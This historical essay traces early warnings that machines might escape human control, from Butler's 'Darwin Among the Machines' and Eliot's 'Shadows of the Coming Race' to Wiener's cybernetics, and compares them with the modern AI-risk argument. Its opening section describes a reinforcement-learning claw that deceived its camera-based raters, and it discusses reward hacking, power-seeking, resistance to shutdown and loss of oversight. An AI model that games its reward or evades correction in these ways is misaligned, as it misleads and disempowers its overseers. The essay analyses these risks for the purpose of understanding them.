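# Early Warnings That Machines Would Pursue the Purpose Given Them, Not the One Intended

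## The Modern Argument and How to Test an Early Text Against It

Between 1863 and 1965, a few writers argued that people might lose control of their machines. The novelists Samuel Butler and George Eliot imagined machines that evolve as animals do. The mathematicians Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good were thinking of early computers, and Wiener thought the danger lay in the purpose that people put into a machine. Researchers today defend a longer argument that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) with the wrong goals could cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues wrote with contributions from more than 100 experts, names Turing, Good and Wiener among the people who raised the concern early. Whether they made today's argument or reached a similar conclusion through different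 reasoning depends on exactly what today's argument contains.

A program that controlled a mechanical claw shows the basic fault on a small scale. Its developers wanted it to grab a ball and trained it by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries things out and comes to repeat whatever earns it reward. The reward came from people watching through a camera. The program learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp on camera, so the people rewarded it. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, take the case from a 2017 report by Dario Amodei and colleagues.

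The program achieved its given purpose without malfunctioning. A machine's given purpose is the goal that people state to it, program into it or reward it for, which here was approval from someone looking at a picture. The intended purpose is what those people wanted, which was a ball in the claw. Researchers call this kind of result specification gaming, or reward hacking when the goal is a training reward.

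A wrong purpose is a different fault from incompetence. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes a trading program that loses money because it misjudges a share price. Its designers did not intend the loss, but the program was pursuing their goal, only badly. Carlsmith keeps the word "misaligned" for behaviour that comes from a fault in the goal itself, which he compares to a heat-seeking missile competently following the wrong target. He admits that he has no rigorous way to separate the two in every case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides safety research in a similar way, with one heading for defining a system's purpose and another for assessing whether the system works as specified.

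Making a machine obey orders more exactly does not ensure that it pursues the intended purpose. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued that literal obedience is itself unsafe, because an order taken literally can call for something harmful. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) adopt his contrast between literal obedience and two looser arrangements, in which the machine applies common sense to the order or works out what the person probably wants. Both bring the machine nearer to the intended purpose, but the more room it has for interpretation, the less its developers can predict what it will do.

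### What "existential" means

The claw program did no harm. The usual definition of the worst outcome comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims could recover. An existential risk is global and allows no recovery. Its bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war with conventional weapons falls outside the definition because humanity could eventually rebuild. Bostrom lists the permanent enslavement of a people beside genocide as an outcome that is terminal for that people. By the same reasoning, the lasting subjection of everyone to machines would count as existential even if nobody died.

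*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that this bar is needlessly high and puts planetary-scale violence in a lesser class. The objection seems fair as a complaint about moral priorities. But the high bar is still useful for sorting old predictions, because it separates writers who feared that machines would ruin trades or win wars from writers who feared irreversible harm.

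Bostrom roughly ranks the ways intelligent life might come to a sudden end. He places a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity may be living. He writes that the makers of such a machine might mistakenly turn a subgoal, a step towards something else, into its supreme goal. In his example, someone tells the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it obeys by converting all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, which kills the person who asked. The goal it was given was to solve the problem, and did not include keeping that person alive.

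### The eight elements

Bostrom's example goes from a harmless request to the end of the world in one sentence, skipping several steps. Written out in full, the modern argument has eight elements.

1. Machines may surpass people in the abilities that confer control, such as planning, research, strategy and persuasion.
2. The given purpose may differ from the intended one, because what people state, program or reward only roughly matches what they want.
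3. Intelligence does not by itself correct a bad goal; the general form of this claim, the orthogonality thesis, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.
4. Most goals favour self-preservation and resource gathering, since a machine that keeps running and has more means will get further with nearly any task (the usual name for this is instrumental convergence).
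5. People may lose the ability to stop or correct the machine, because it acts too fast for them, evades their checks or resists, or because they have come to depend on it.
6. Improvement may become very fast once machines do the work of designing better machines.
7. Training may produce a goal nobody specified, even where the reward was correct, a fault that researchers call goal misgeneralization.
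8. The result may be existential in Bostrom's sense.

The argument needs only some of these eight elements. A badly stated purpose (2) and a training process that goes astray (7) are alternative sources of a bad goal, and either is enough. Fast improvement (6) leaves people less time to react, but the argument can also be made with slow improvement. The other five must all hold. Superior intelligence alone does not settle who controls whom. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. A bad goal alone is not enough either. He imagines a system in charge of an electrical grid that, because of a fault in its goals, sends power to only one of two towns during certain storms. People in the other town may suffer badly, but the system is not trying to gain computing power or to keep anyone from switching it off, and the future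 of humanity is not at stake. The fourth element makes a bad goal dangerous on the largest scale, and the fifth makes the damage permanent.

### How recent statements fit, and who rejects them

Carlsmith's version is the easiest to compare because he numbers his six premises. The first is that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build systems that make plans, represent with reasonable accuracy how power would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. The second is that people will have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems. The third is that it will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy. The fourth is that some deployed systems will seek power in these ways and cause, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage. The fifth is that this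 power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, and the sixth is that this loss will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability assuming the earlier ones hold. In April 2021 he put the probability that all six are true at about 5 per cent, and in May 2022 he raised it to above 10 per cent.

Most of this matches the eight elements. Carlsmith deliberately leaves out very fast improvement, which he does not regard as essential. His premise about incentives has no counterpart among the eight, which describe machines and include little about why people would hand anything over to them. He also states explicitly that the machine must plan, which is only implicit in the fourth element. A device that does not choose its actions by their expected results has no use for resources or survival, whatever its goal. Both points matter for the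 older texts, which sometimes give more space to the owners' motives than to how the machine works.

Ngo and colleagues rebuild the argument around how developers now train AI systems, first on large bodies of data and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They cover reward hacking, learned goals that nobody chose, power-seeking, and the faster progress that would follow if AI systems automated AI research. They also respond to the hope that a very capable system would understand and adopt the goals its developers intended. They reply that the training procedure, not the system, selects those goals, and that it selects for low error and simplicity rather than desirability.

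Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make the starkest version of the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's argument rests mainly on the seventh element, that training shapes behaviour from outside and gives developers almost no control over the resulting drives. A critical response, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases the core of the book in the same way. The argument also doesn't require an extreme reading of the first element. In the book's illustrative story, a system no smarter than a moderately gifted genius could still outcompete humanity because it can copy itself instantly, think faster and work without breaks.

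MIRI's *The Problem* ranks the two sources of bad goals. It treats choosing the wrong goal for a machine as an unsolved problem, but the failure to get any chosen goal into the machine as a more fundamental one. In MIRI's view, developers are so far from being able to make wishes that they are not on course for a disaster in which a wish comes true too literally. If MIRI is right, anyone who warned about the purpose put into a machine described a real fault, but not the one MIRI expects to come first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes both faults, which it calls goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation, but does not rank them.

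That report is also more cautious about where the faults lead. It treats loss of control as a hypothesised scenario that requires three things at once: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a setting in which people have given the system the access and permissions to do damage. Like Carlsmith's premise about incentives, the third condition concerns human decisions. The report distinguishes active loss of control, in which systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people gradually lose control by relying on machines for too many decisions. The passive kind can happen without a bad goal or any resistance from the system. An author who foresaw only the passive kind therefore reached the fifth element through dependence, without the second or the fourth.

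According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts who find the catastrophic scenarios implausible mostly reject one of two elements of the argument. Some reject the first, holding that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities. Others reject the fifth because they expect monitoring to find dangerous behaviour and prevent it. The physicist Michael Nielsen accepts the conclusion but argues for it differently. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that the fundamental danger is the sheer power that superintelligence would confer, together with easier access to dangerous technologies, and that many people wrongly dismiss the whole risk because they find a rogue machine implausible. His version keeps the eighth element and relies little on the elements about goals.

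*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a forum copy of an essay by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, begins with another complaint, that the AI safety community has no standard argument for critics to answer. The differences just described partly support this complaint. The essay's charge that the stories of doom are unfalsifiable applies less well to Carlsmith, who chose 2070 partly because many of his readers should live to see his claims confirmed or refuted. Carlsmith is also among the critics of the Yudkowsky and Soares book in the list that accompanies 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, so someone can accept most of the elements without sharing the certainty of the book's title.

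Experiments have not settled whether the modern argument is right. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 recent studies of eight properties that would contribute to loss of control, including self-preservation, reward hacking, goal misgeneralization and strategic deception. They asked whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, covered the property's full scope, and produced a result that would carry over to real use. None of the studies did well on the last point. The reviewers' overall verdict is "weakly plausible", which describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The studies covered systems available up to mid-2025, which were already a generation old when the review appeared, and the reviewers hold that the theoretical argument remains neither confirmed nor refuted. For now, comparing an early text with the modern argument mostly means comparing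 two pieces of reasoning, because the modern one has not been proven.

### Reading an old text without reading the future into it

Anyone who knows these eight elements will start to see them in old books. The historian Quentin Skinner gave the classic warning against this in *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969), arguing that a reader's expectations can turn the history of ideas into mythology. One of his targets is the claim that John Locke's theory of signs was "an anticipation of Berkeley's metaphysics". Skinner calls all remarks of this kind meaningless, because Locke can scarcely have intended to anticipate Berkeley. He also says it makes no sense to hold that a writer failed to do something unless the writer had, and could have had, the intention of trying. By this reasoning, a writer in 1863 can't be faulted for not discussing training rewards.

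Skinner is just as strict about influence. The claims that Hobbes influenced Locke and that Bolingbroke influenced Burke both fail his test. A similarity between Wiener and a researcher of the 2020s would not by itself show that the researcher learned anything from Wiener, though a citation would be some evidence.

How far to follow Skinner is disputed. *The Role of Contexts in Understanding and Explanation* replies that studying the linguistic context of an utterance is useful but not necessary for understanding it. A middle course seems workable here. We can ask whether Wiener said that a machine might carry out a purpose other than the one its owner had in mind, and whether he gave a reason, because he could have meant that without any idea of a modern neural network. Asking whether he anticipated "AI safety" is a mistake for the reason Skinner gives. Nor could Wiener have meant to classify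 the outcome as an existential risk, a category that Bostrom defined in 2002. If he described a disaster with no recovery, a reader today may call it existential, provided the reader makes clear that the label is their own.

The test is therefore to grade each element separately, reading the words as their author meant them and in light of the machines the author knew. An element is argued for when the text gives a reason that ought to sway someone who doubts it, such as a mechanism, a worked case, or an analogy whose relevance the author explains. It is only asserted when the author states or assumes it without giving such a reason. It is absent when the reader has to supply it, even if it follows easily from what the author wrote, and most overreading comes from grading such elements as asserted.

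Bostrom's paragraph on the calculating device is a good test case because a text from 2002 is recent enough that anachronism is not a concern. Bostrom argues briefly that the given purpose may go wrong, offering the promotion of a subgoal as a mechanism and the mathematical problem as an example. He openly assumes that the machine would have the power to carry out its goal. The existential result is part of the imagined case and has no separate support. The paragraph never states that intelligence does not correct a bad goal, although the story depends on it, since a machine that acted on what the questioner obviously meant would not have turned the solar system into a calculating device. Fast improvement and goals that arise in training are also absent.

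Resource gathering is harder to grade. The machine in the example takes everything there is, but Bostrom makes the claim only about this one goal, not about most goals, so the paragraph illustrates the fourth element without stating it. The same problem recurs in the older texts, and the stricter reading is safer. A story in which a machine seizes resources or resists its owner should count as making the general claim only where its author draws that conclusion. Bostrom refers his readers to a fuller analysis elsewhere, so these grades apply to one paragraph and not to everything he had worked out by then.

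## Machine Evolution in Samuel Butler and George Eliot, 1863 to 1879

On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". Samuel Butler, a young Englishman who ran a sheep station in the colony, had written it after reading Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. He applied Darwin's theory to levers, watches and steam engines, concluded that machines would come to rule the earth, and called on his readers to destroy them all. In 1872 he expanded the idea into three chapters of a novel. Turing and Wiener both later drew on his work.

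Butler understood the theory he was borrowing from Darwin. Six months before the letter, he had explained it in the same newspaper, in a dialogue that R. A. Streatfeild reprinted in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). The dialogue says that plants and animals breed faster than their food supply allows, and that offspring differ slightly from their parents and can pass on some of these differences. When food runs short, the individuals with helpful differences survive and breed, so the species changes over an immense time. Butler used the example of cats that settlers had brought to New Zealand. Once the cats had eaten most of the quail and larks, the weak ones would starve and the cunning ones would survive. Darwin saw the dialogue and tried to get a magazine to reprint it, praising its "clear and accurate" view of his theory.

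### The letter of 1863

Butler begins by tracing the descent of all machinery from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day. He writes that plants developed out of minerals, that animals followed plants, and that a mechanical kingdom has now sprung up. The machines of 1863, in his account, are only the prehistoric ancestors of those to come.

Machines do not starve, so Butler needs a substitute for natural selection, and he proposes "subservience to the use of man". People copy the machines that serve them and abandon the rest, and so act as the machines' breeders. As playful evidence of descent, Butler points to the little knob under the bowl of his tobacco pipe. It had once been a broad, flat foot that kept the heat off the table, and it had shrunk until it was as useless as a rudimentary organ in an animal. He also suggests that watches had descended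 from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction.

The breeders keep adding what Butler calls "self-regulating, self-acting power", and he expects it to do for machines what intellect has done for people. This leads to his central claim that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He does not explain how self-regulation would grow into anything like intellect. He expects it to because machinery has advanced quickly, from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, while plants and animals have hardly changed. That trend is some evidence that machines may surpass people, though it is weak.

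These successors will feel no avarice, jealousy or ambition, and their minds will enjoy "the contentment of a spirit that knows no wants". People will look up to them as morally better than themselves. Butler's machines rule even though they want nothing, which is almost the reverse of the modern argument that a machine is dangerous because of what it pursues.

In Butler's account, machines rule because people look after them. People will feed them, repair them and help them reproduce, and will be to machines what horses and dogs now are to people. Butler thinks people will be "probably better off" that way. He reasons that machines will need people and so will treat them kindly. If every animal in Britain died and the country could get nothing from abroad, he argues, the loss of human life would be terrible, and machines without people would fare as badly or worse.

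This reassurance is temporary, because Butler says that machines depend on people for the continuance of their species only until they develop reproductive organs of their own. He expects people to work towards that, because "man's interest lies in that direction", although he thinks the day is remote. He gives no reason in the letter for the machines to keep people after that.

Meanwhile more people every day spend their lives tending and improving machinery. "The upshot is simply a question of time", Butler writes, and he proposes that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed against them". He takes any reply that society cannot do without machines as proof that people are already enslaved. This doesn't follow, since people cannot do without rain either, and rain does not rule them. But the letter does give dependence as a reason why people might lose the power to stop their machines.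 The result would be worldwide and lasting, so a reader today might call it existential under Bostrom's definition, though Butler describes it as rather comfortable.

### Machines as limbs

In July 1865 Butler, by then back in England, argued both sides of the question in print. On 1 July a London paper, the *Reasoner*, published "The Mechanical Creation", an enlarged version of his 1863 letter. On 29 July *The Press* published "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "a tipsy late-night meditation"). Its narrator, who has had one glass of hot whisky and water, tells readers not to follow "a previous correspondent of this paper" (Cellarius) in treating machines as animals that will triumph over mankind.

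The essay, also in *Canterbury Pieces*, treats machines as extra limbs. It argues that animals' bodies change only by chance and over millions of years, but that after some ape learned to carry a stick, its descendants discovered they could add to their own bodies by forethought. It therefore calls a human being a "vertebrate machinate mammal", a creature whose body lies partly outside its skin. On this view, an umbrella is an organ for wet weather, a pocket-book is a memory, and a railway train is an enormous foot that five hundred people can share.

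If a machine is a limb, it can no more conquer its owner than a leg can, and the question becomes who owns the machines. Butler argues that rich and poor differ more in their physical organisation than the so-called races do, because a rich man can attach a steamship to himself whenever he likes and a poor man cannot. He therefore calls the Rothschild banking family "the most astonishing organisms that the world has ever yet seen".

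Both pieces describe people as products of their machinery. The essay calls them "children of the plough, the spade, and the ship", which formed their minds as well as their habits. The pieces differ on whether machines are part of the person who uses them. The essay's view that machines are limbs is convincing for a stick or a pair of spectacles, which do nothing until someone uses them. It is less convincing for the self-acting machinery on which the 1863 letter relied, a difficulty the essay does not discuss.

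### The treatise in *Erewhon*

Butler made the argument at greatest length in *Erewhon* (1872). The narrator crosses a mountain range into an unknown country whose people have destroyed much of their machinery. About five hundred years earlier, a learned treatise had convinced them that machines would supplant humanity, and the civil war that followed reportedly halved the population. The narrator translates the treatise in chapters 23 to 25, skipping the parts he cannot follow. Butler therefore presents the reasoning indirectly, through an Erewhonian author and a puzzled English translator. Project Gutenberg distributes his 1901 revision. He says in its preface that he added about sixty pages across the book and tried to blend them in, so a given sentence may be later than 1872.

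The chapter *The Book of the Machines* starts with consciousness. Its Erewhonian author argues that anyone who had watched the young earth cool from a hot ball would have thought it impossible for a mind to come out of it, and would have been wrong. No one can therefore rule out a further kind of mind, as different from an animal's as an animal's is from a plant's. The author also describes a fly-eating plant that closes on insects but ignores raindrops, and a potato in a dark cellar that sends its shoots towards the window. The author reasons that either such mechanical behaviour already includes a little consciousness, in which case the higher machines may have the germs of it too, or people descended from things that had none, in which case conscious machines could descend from unconscious ones.

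The dilemma proves only a possibility, and the author turns it into a warning by pointing to the speed of machine development. He supposes that conscious beings have existed for some twenty million years, and contrasts this with the strides machines have made in the last thousand. He fears no existing machine, only "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different", and he expects no matching advance in human powers. He also rejects the hope that people could govern stronger machines by moral influence, because he doubts that anyone could safely rely on "the moral sense of any machine". This reverses Butler's 1863 argument, in which machines were going to be people's moral superiors. At most, the author asserts something close to the third element, that intelligence does not correct a bad goal, since he gives no reason for his distrust and does not mention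 goals.

Critics within the story object that machines cannot become a form of life because they do not breed. Butler's author grants that steam engines will never have young, but replies that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, and no one says that clover lacks a reproductive system. People may be to machines what the bee is to the clover. The critics also object that machines do not produce their own kind, since a thimble never made a thimble. He replies that a steam engine is more like a city than a single creature, because each of its parts has its own specialised breeders. This describes manufacturing well. The comparison with the bee is weaker, because a bee cannot be persuaded to stop visiting clover. The treatise was meant to persuade people to stop helping machines reproduce, and its success depends on whether they can.

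The argument about will takes up much of chapter 25, the concluding part of *The Machines*. An engine seems to have no will of its own, while its driver can stop it whenever he pleases. But the driver chooses to stop only where his employers have told him to or where something blocks the line. He obeys them because they give him food and warmth, which are also what the engine runs on. The author concludes that people and machines differ mainly in degree. He admits that a machine copes badly with the unexpected, but he points to the way an engine oils itself and to the governor, a device by which a steam engine regulates its own power, and asks what a hundred thousand years of such improvements would produce. The argument answers the objection that machines have no will by making people seem more like machines, but it gives no evidence that machines will ever want anything.

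### Why the Erewhonians could not easily stop

Butler's author also answers a more serious objection, that machines must always remain servants because they exist only because they serve people and die out when they fail to. He accepts that machines survive by serving, but argues that they "serve that they may rule" and that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". If people lost every tool and machine-made thing, along with the knowledge of how to make more, he says, humanity would be extinct in six weeks.

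The process he describes involves no plot, although the phrase suggests one. People who use the best machines thrive, while those who neglect machines or keep inferior ones fall behind their competitors and become uncomfortable or perhaps die. Machines cannot struggle against one another as animals do, so they have "got man to do their struggling for them". Each owner acts sensibly, and together they improve machinery as fast as they can, whether or not any of them wants the eventual result.

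Giving up machines would also be dreadful. *The Machines* explains that steam power has allowed the population to grow, so withdrawing it suddenly would leave far too many people to feed. It compares the effect to doubling the population overnight with no extra food. People must therefore choose between great suffering now and gradual displacement later, and stopping becomes more harmful as they become more dependent on machines. This is the best argument in the book, and it doesn't require machines to be alive, conscious or capable of breeding. It closely matches the passive loss of control that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes.

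The author then turns to people who would accept the outcome. They repeat the 1863 letter's passage about kindly treatment in nearly the same words, and add that the change may take ten thousand years, or ten times that, and that there will never be "such a clashing of desires between man and the machines" as to lead to a fight. The author disputes none of these predictions. He answers that he could not bear to think of his race as ever surpassed, any more than he could bear to think that his ancestors were once something other than human. This is surely a joke at his expense, since his treatise is built on evolution. It also means that his case against comfortable subjection rests on pride. In the modern argument, Bostrom answers the same difficulty with a definition, counting a permanent loss of humanity's potential as a catastrophe however pleasant it may be.

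One opponent published a serious reply, for which Butler reused "Lucubratio Ebria", including the umbrella, the train and the "machinate mammal". The opponent saw a different danger, that machines might equalise people's powers and weaken competition so much that the unfit would survive, until the human body itself became a rudimentary organ. The Erewhonians thought the attack on machines was the better argument.

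"The Book of the Machines", the treatise in Butler's *Erewhon*, calls for an end to all further mechanical progress and the destruction of the past three hundred years' improvements, though it describes five hundred as preferable. The Erewhonians settled on 271 years after several years of wrangling over a mangle used by washerwomen. They finally ruled the mangle dangerous, and the limit just excluded it from the machines they could keep. The exact number is absurd, but the principle makes sense. If the danger lies in the rate of improvement, a ban has to cover new inventions and enough recent ones to keep the process from restarting. The victors burned the engineers' workshops and the treatises on mechanics for the same purpose.

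Butler adds that the anti-machinists fought the war with every known improvement in weaponry, and that several new weapons came out of it. Even the party opposed to machines needed them while it had an enemy. The ban still held after the war. Scholars later worked out from hidden fragments what the forbidden machines had done, but they studied them as curiosities, and no sane person would have thought of bringing them back. People in the novel do stop the machines, though only after a terrible war, and the loss of control is predicted but never happens.

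### Whether Butler meant it

Some reviewers in 1872 took the chapters on machines as an attempt to make Darwin's theory look ridiculous. Butler had published the book anonymously, and a magazine announced his authorship on 25 May, according to the Darwin Correspondence Project. He had already written to Darwin on 11 May to explain himself. He called the idea that machines will supplant humanity an "obviously absurd theory", which he had first developed "for mere fun" and "without a particle of serious meaning". He said he had put it in the novel to show how easy it is to make an absurdity plausible. In his preface to the second edition, dated 9 June, he described the chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" and hinted that he was aiming at a particular book, which he refused to name.

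Butler admired Darwin intensely and feared he had insulted him, so he had good reason to play the idea down in this letter. Emma Darwin's diary, which the Darwin Correspondence Project cites, mentions a visit from Butler on 19 May.

But what Butler wrote when he had nobody to placate also suggests that, if he held either view of machines in earnest, it was probably that they are limbs. He had already argued for this view over its opposite in "Lucubratio Ebria". In his 1901 preface he says that it led him to the biological theory of his book *Life and Habit*, which he still thought quite sound. A signed opinion in *The Press* was also not necessarily his own. He told Darwin in 1865 that during the newspaper quarrel over his Darwin dialogue he had written in under a different character and criticised his own work.

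But Butler kept returning to the idea for nine years, rewriting and enlarging the letter for the *Reasoner* and then again for the novel. That could mean that he thought the idea had merit, or only that he knew it was one of his best pieces. Later readers have divided too. *Samuel Butler's Contributions to Biological Philosophy* (Allen, 2023) notes that critics widely rate *Erewhon* among the best English satires. A web page titled *darwin among the machines* reports that Lewis Mumford, the historian of technology, discounted only the 1863 letter's closing call for destruction and took the rest seriously, which is hard to reconcile with what Butler told Darwin.

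Butler seems to have constructed an argument for machine supremacy without believing its conclusion, but parts of the argument may still be good. By his own account, the trick lies in the analogy between machines and living things. The treatise's case about competition and what people would lose by giving up steam does not need that analogy. A reader can take this part seriously without claiming that Butler foresaw anything.

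### Eliot's unconscious machines

The novelist George Eliot (Mary Ann Evans) took up the subject in her last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such*, a collection of essays with an invented narrator, Theophrastus. In *Shadows of the Coming Race* (1879), he argues with his friend Trost, who expects machines to take over all the ugly and exhausting work and free human minds for higher things. Theophrastus fears that machines will take over more than that. He has seen one at the Bank of England that weighs gold sovereigns and rejects the bad ones in a fraction of a second. This machine was real, and the Bank had used it regularly since 1866, according to *Artificial Intelligence* by the literary scholar Helen Small (2020). Theophrastus has also heard of a machine that draws correct conclusions from premises, and he supposes that someone will improve it until it can find true premises as well.

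Trost's reply resembles Butler's limb theory. He says machines are extensions of the human body, and people have to build them, feed them and read their results. "When we cease, they cease," he says. Theophrastus answers that if better machines need less and less attention, as Trost says, they may eventually need none, and may feed, repair and reproduce themselves. He adds that every new device brings into play "more conditions than its inventor foresaw", so this could happen "either by man's contrivance or as an unforeseen result". He asks Trost to show why it should not.

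That puts the burden of proof on the doubter. Small rightly objects that Theophrastus moves too quickly from processes nobody can know about to emphatic claims about their consequences. Not knowing what would prevent something is a poor reason to expect it. His extrapolation from less attention to none is better, because it at least starts from a trend that Trost accepts.

In Eliot's essay, people decline before the machines replace them. With less and less to do, most become pale and feeble, like the characters in fables whose demons finish every task too soon and demand another. The few remaining thinkers wear out their nerves trying to follow what the machines reveal. Once the machines can reproduce, natural selection drives the human race to extinction, which clearly counts as an existential catastrophe. Butler's machines kept people because they needed human help to reproduce, but Eliot's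 reproduce without it.

Butler's Erewhonian author tried to show that machines might become conscious, but Eliot's narrator, Theophrastus, thinks they will supplant humans because they lack consciousness. He calls it "an idle parasite on the grand sequence of things", which makes people fuss and screech over their work without helping them do it. Machines waste no effort on this. He suggests that the earth may end up full of beings that carry on the equivalent of speeches and debates with "no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence".

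This step is useful because it separates what a machine can do from whether it feels anything, and the modern argument depends only on what the machine can do. But the reason given for it is weak. If awareness were pure waste, natural selection should have removed it from animals long ago. Theophrastus says only that human bodies "happened to be accompanied" by it, which doesn't explain why it survived.

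Eliot was probably no more committed to the prediction than Butler was. When Trost angrily asks whose premises these are, Theophrastus answers that they seem to be flying about in the air and that "Nobody really holds them." Small reads the essay as a parody of writing about the future, in which neither speaker has any authority. She disagrees with the critic James Buzard, who suspected that Eliot might half share her narrator's impatience with humanity.

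The premises were certainly circulating at the time. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a book chapter on nineteenth-century ideas of evolving machines, credits the botanist Asa Gray with possibly the first comparison between biological and technological evolution, in 1860, and identifies at least three authors who wrote at length about self-reproducing machines over the next twenty years. Small traces Eliot's title to Edward Bulwer Lytton's novel *The Coming Race* (1871). A commenter on an online copy of *Shadows of the Coming Race* thinks the essay mostly echoes *Erewhon*, which is plausible, but a resemblance alone does not establish it. Readers had made a similar inference about Butler, attributing the success of *Erewhon* to Bulwer Lytton's book, although Butler had finished all of *Erewhon* except the last twenty pages and a few insertions before he saw *The Coming Race* advertised.

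### Survival by selection

Nobody in these texts gives a machine a purpose that goes wrong. Butler's engines haul, pump and calculate just as their owners wish, and their power over people grows because they do it so well. Each owner buys a machine for a purpose and gets what he intended, but nobody intends the combined effect of all the purchases. The second element of the modern argument is therefore absent.

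Two passages resemble the warning that machines would pursue the purpose given them rather than the one intended, but both concern other problems. Eliot's remark about unforeseen conditions concerns side effects of how a machine is built, not what anyone asked it to do. The Erewhonian author complains that machines have preyed on people's preference for material over spiritual interests, but there the fault lies in people's wishes, which the machines fulfill accurately.

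Butler and Eliot describe machines that keep themselves going, which resembles the fourth element. The modern reasoning for that element, instrumental convergence, differs because it requires a machine that has a goal and can foresee what would defeat it. A single such machine would be enough, and from its first day it could recognize that staying switched on would help it reach its goal.

Selection can give machines features that keep them running without the machines having any goals or foresight. Suppose a factory sells one engine that oils itself and another that seizes up when its attendant forgets to oil it. Owners prefer the first, so the factory makes more of it and drops the second. After many rounds of such choices, most engines in use will have features that keep them running. In *The Machines*, Butler describes owners "selecting" this way when they keep the improvements that protect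 an engine against emergencies. Eliot's narrator makes the point more abstractly when he says that the fittest things are made of "the most persistent groups of movements".

This route needs many machines, a way to copy them, a lot of time, and someone or something to select among them. As long as people do the selecting, they could in principle choose machines that are easy to give up. Butler argues that competition prevents them from doing so, and Eliot argues that machines will eventually reproduce without people.

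These texts contain less of the modern argument than they may seem to. The potato in the cellar takes every advantage it can from its surroundings, which looks like resource gathering, but Butler uses it to make a point about consciousness and never claims that most goals lead to such behaviour. Machines improve alarmingly fast in *Erewhon*, but people make the improvements, so the sixth element is missing in its modern sense. Although selection gives machines traits that nobody specified, which may remind a reader of goals that arise in training, no machine in these texts learns or acquires a goal that its makers did not choose.

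The two routes also predict different behaviour when people try to replace a machine. A machine that values its own goal has reason to resist a successor with a different goal, even a better-built one. The Erewhonian author expects no such resistance, writing that machines "bear no malice" when people wipe out an entire kind of them, so long as a superior kind takes its place. In Butler's version, people can no longer give up machinery as a whole, though an owner can still scrap any engine he likes.

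## Wiener and Turing on Learning Machines, 1948 to 1954

Butler and Eliot had no serious way to say that a machine had a purpose. By 1943 engineers were building weapons that steered themselves to a target, and a short paper published that year defined purpose in a way that applied to them. Norbert Wiener, who wrote the paper with two colleagues, spent the next decade working out what might be dangerous about such machines. He visited Alan Turing in England in 1947 and discussed his ideas with him, but Turing's own warnings, in 1951, were about a different danger.

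### Purpose without a mind

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) ignore an object's internal workings and look only at how outside events change it and how it changes its surroundings. They call behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. A torpedo striking a ship and a hand closing on a glass of water both fit this definition.

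Most machines have no purpose in this sense. A clock's designer had a purpose, but the clock is not moving towards any final state. A gun may serve someone's purpose, but hitting a target is not part of how the gun itself works. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" says that a target-seeking torpedo does have an intrinsic purpose, because signals from the target keep correcting its course.

Engineers call this kind of correction negative feedback. The machine compares its present state with its goal and acts to reduce the difference. Wiener (1948) gives the algebra in *Cybernetics*, the book that made the new science of control and communication widely known. Let *X* be the order, and let the motor multiply its input by *A*. The machine subtracts a fraction *λ* of the motor's output from the order, so the motor receives *Y* = *X* − *λAY*. The motor's output, *AY*, is therefore *AX*/(1 + *λA*).

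If *A* is 100 and *λ* is 1, the output is about 0.99 times the order. If a heavy load then halves the motor's strength to 50, the output falls only to about 0.98 times the order. Because the machine still does nearly what the order requires, an outside observer is tempted to say that it is trying.

Feedback can also go wrong, because a correction that arrives late may push in the wrong direction. Where *λA* equals −1, the formula has no finite answer, and in practice the machine swings back and forth more and more widely. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether people ever behave like this when they reach for something. He answered at once that they do, often after an injury to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. Such patients can sit still, but a glass of water swings more and more wildly as they bring it to their mouths. The three men took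 this as evidence that people also steer many voluntary movements by feedback.

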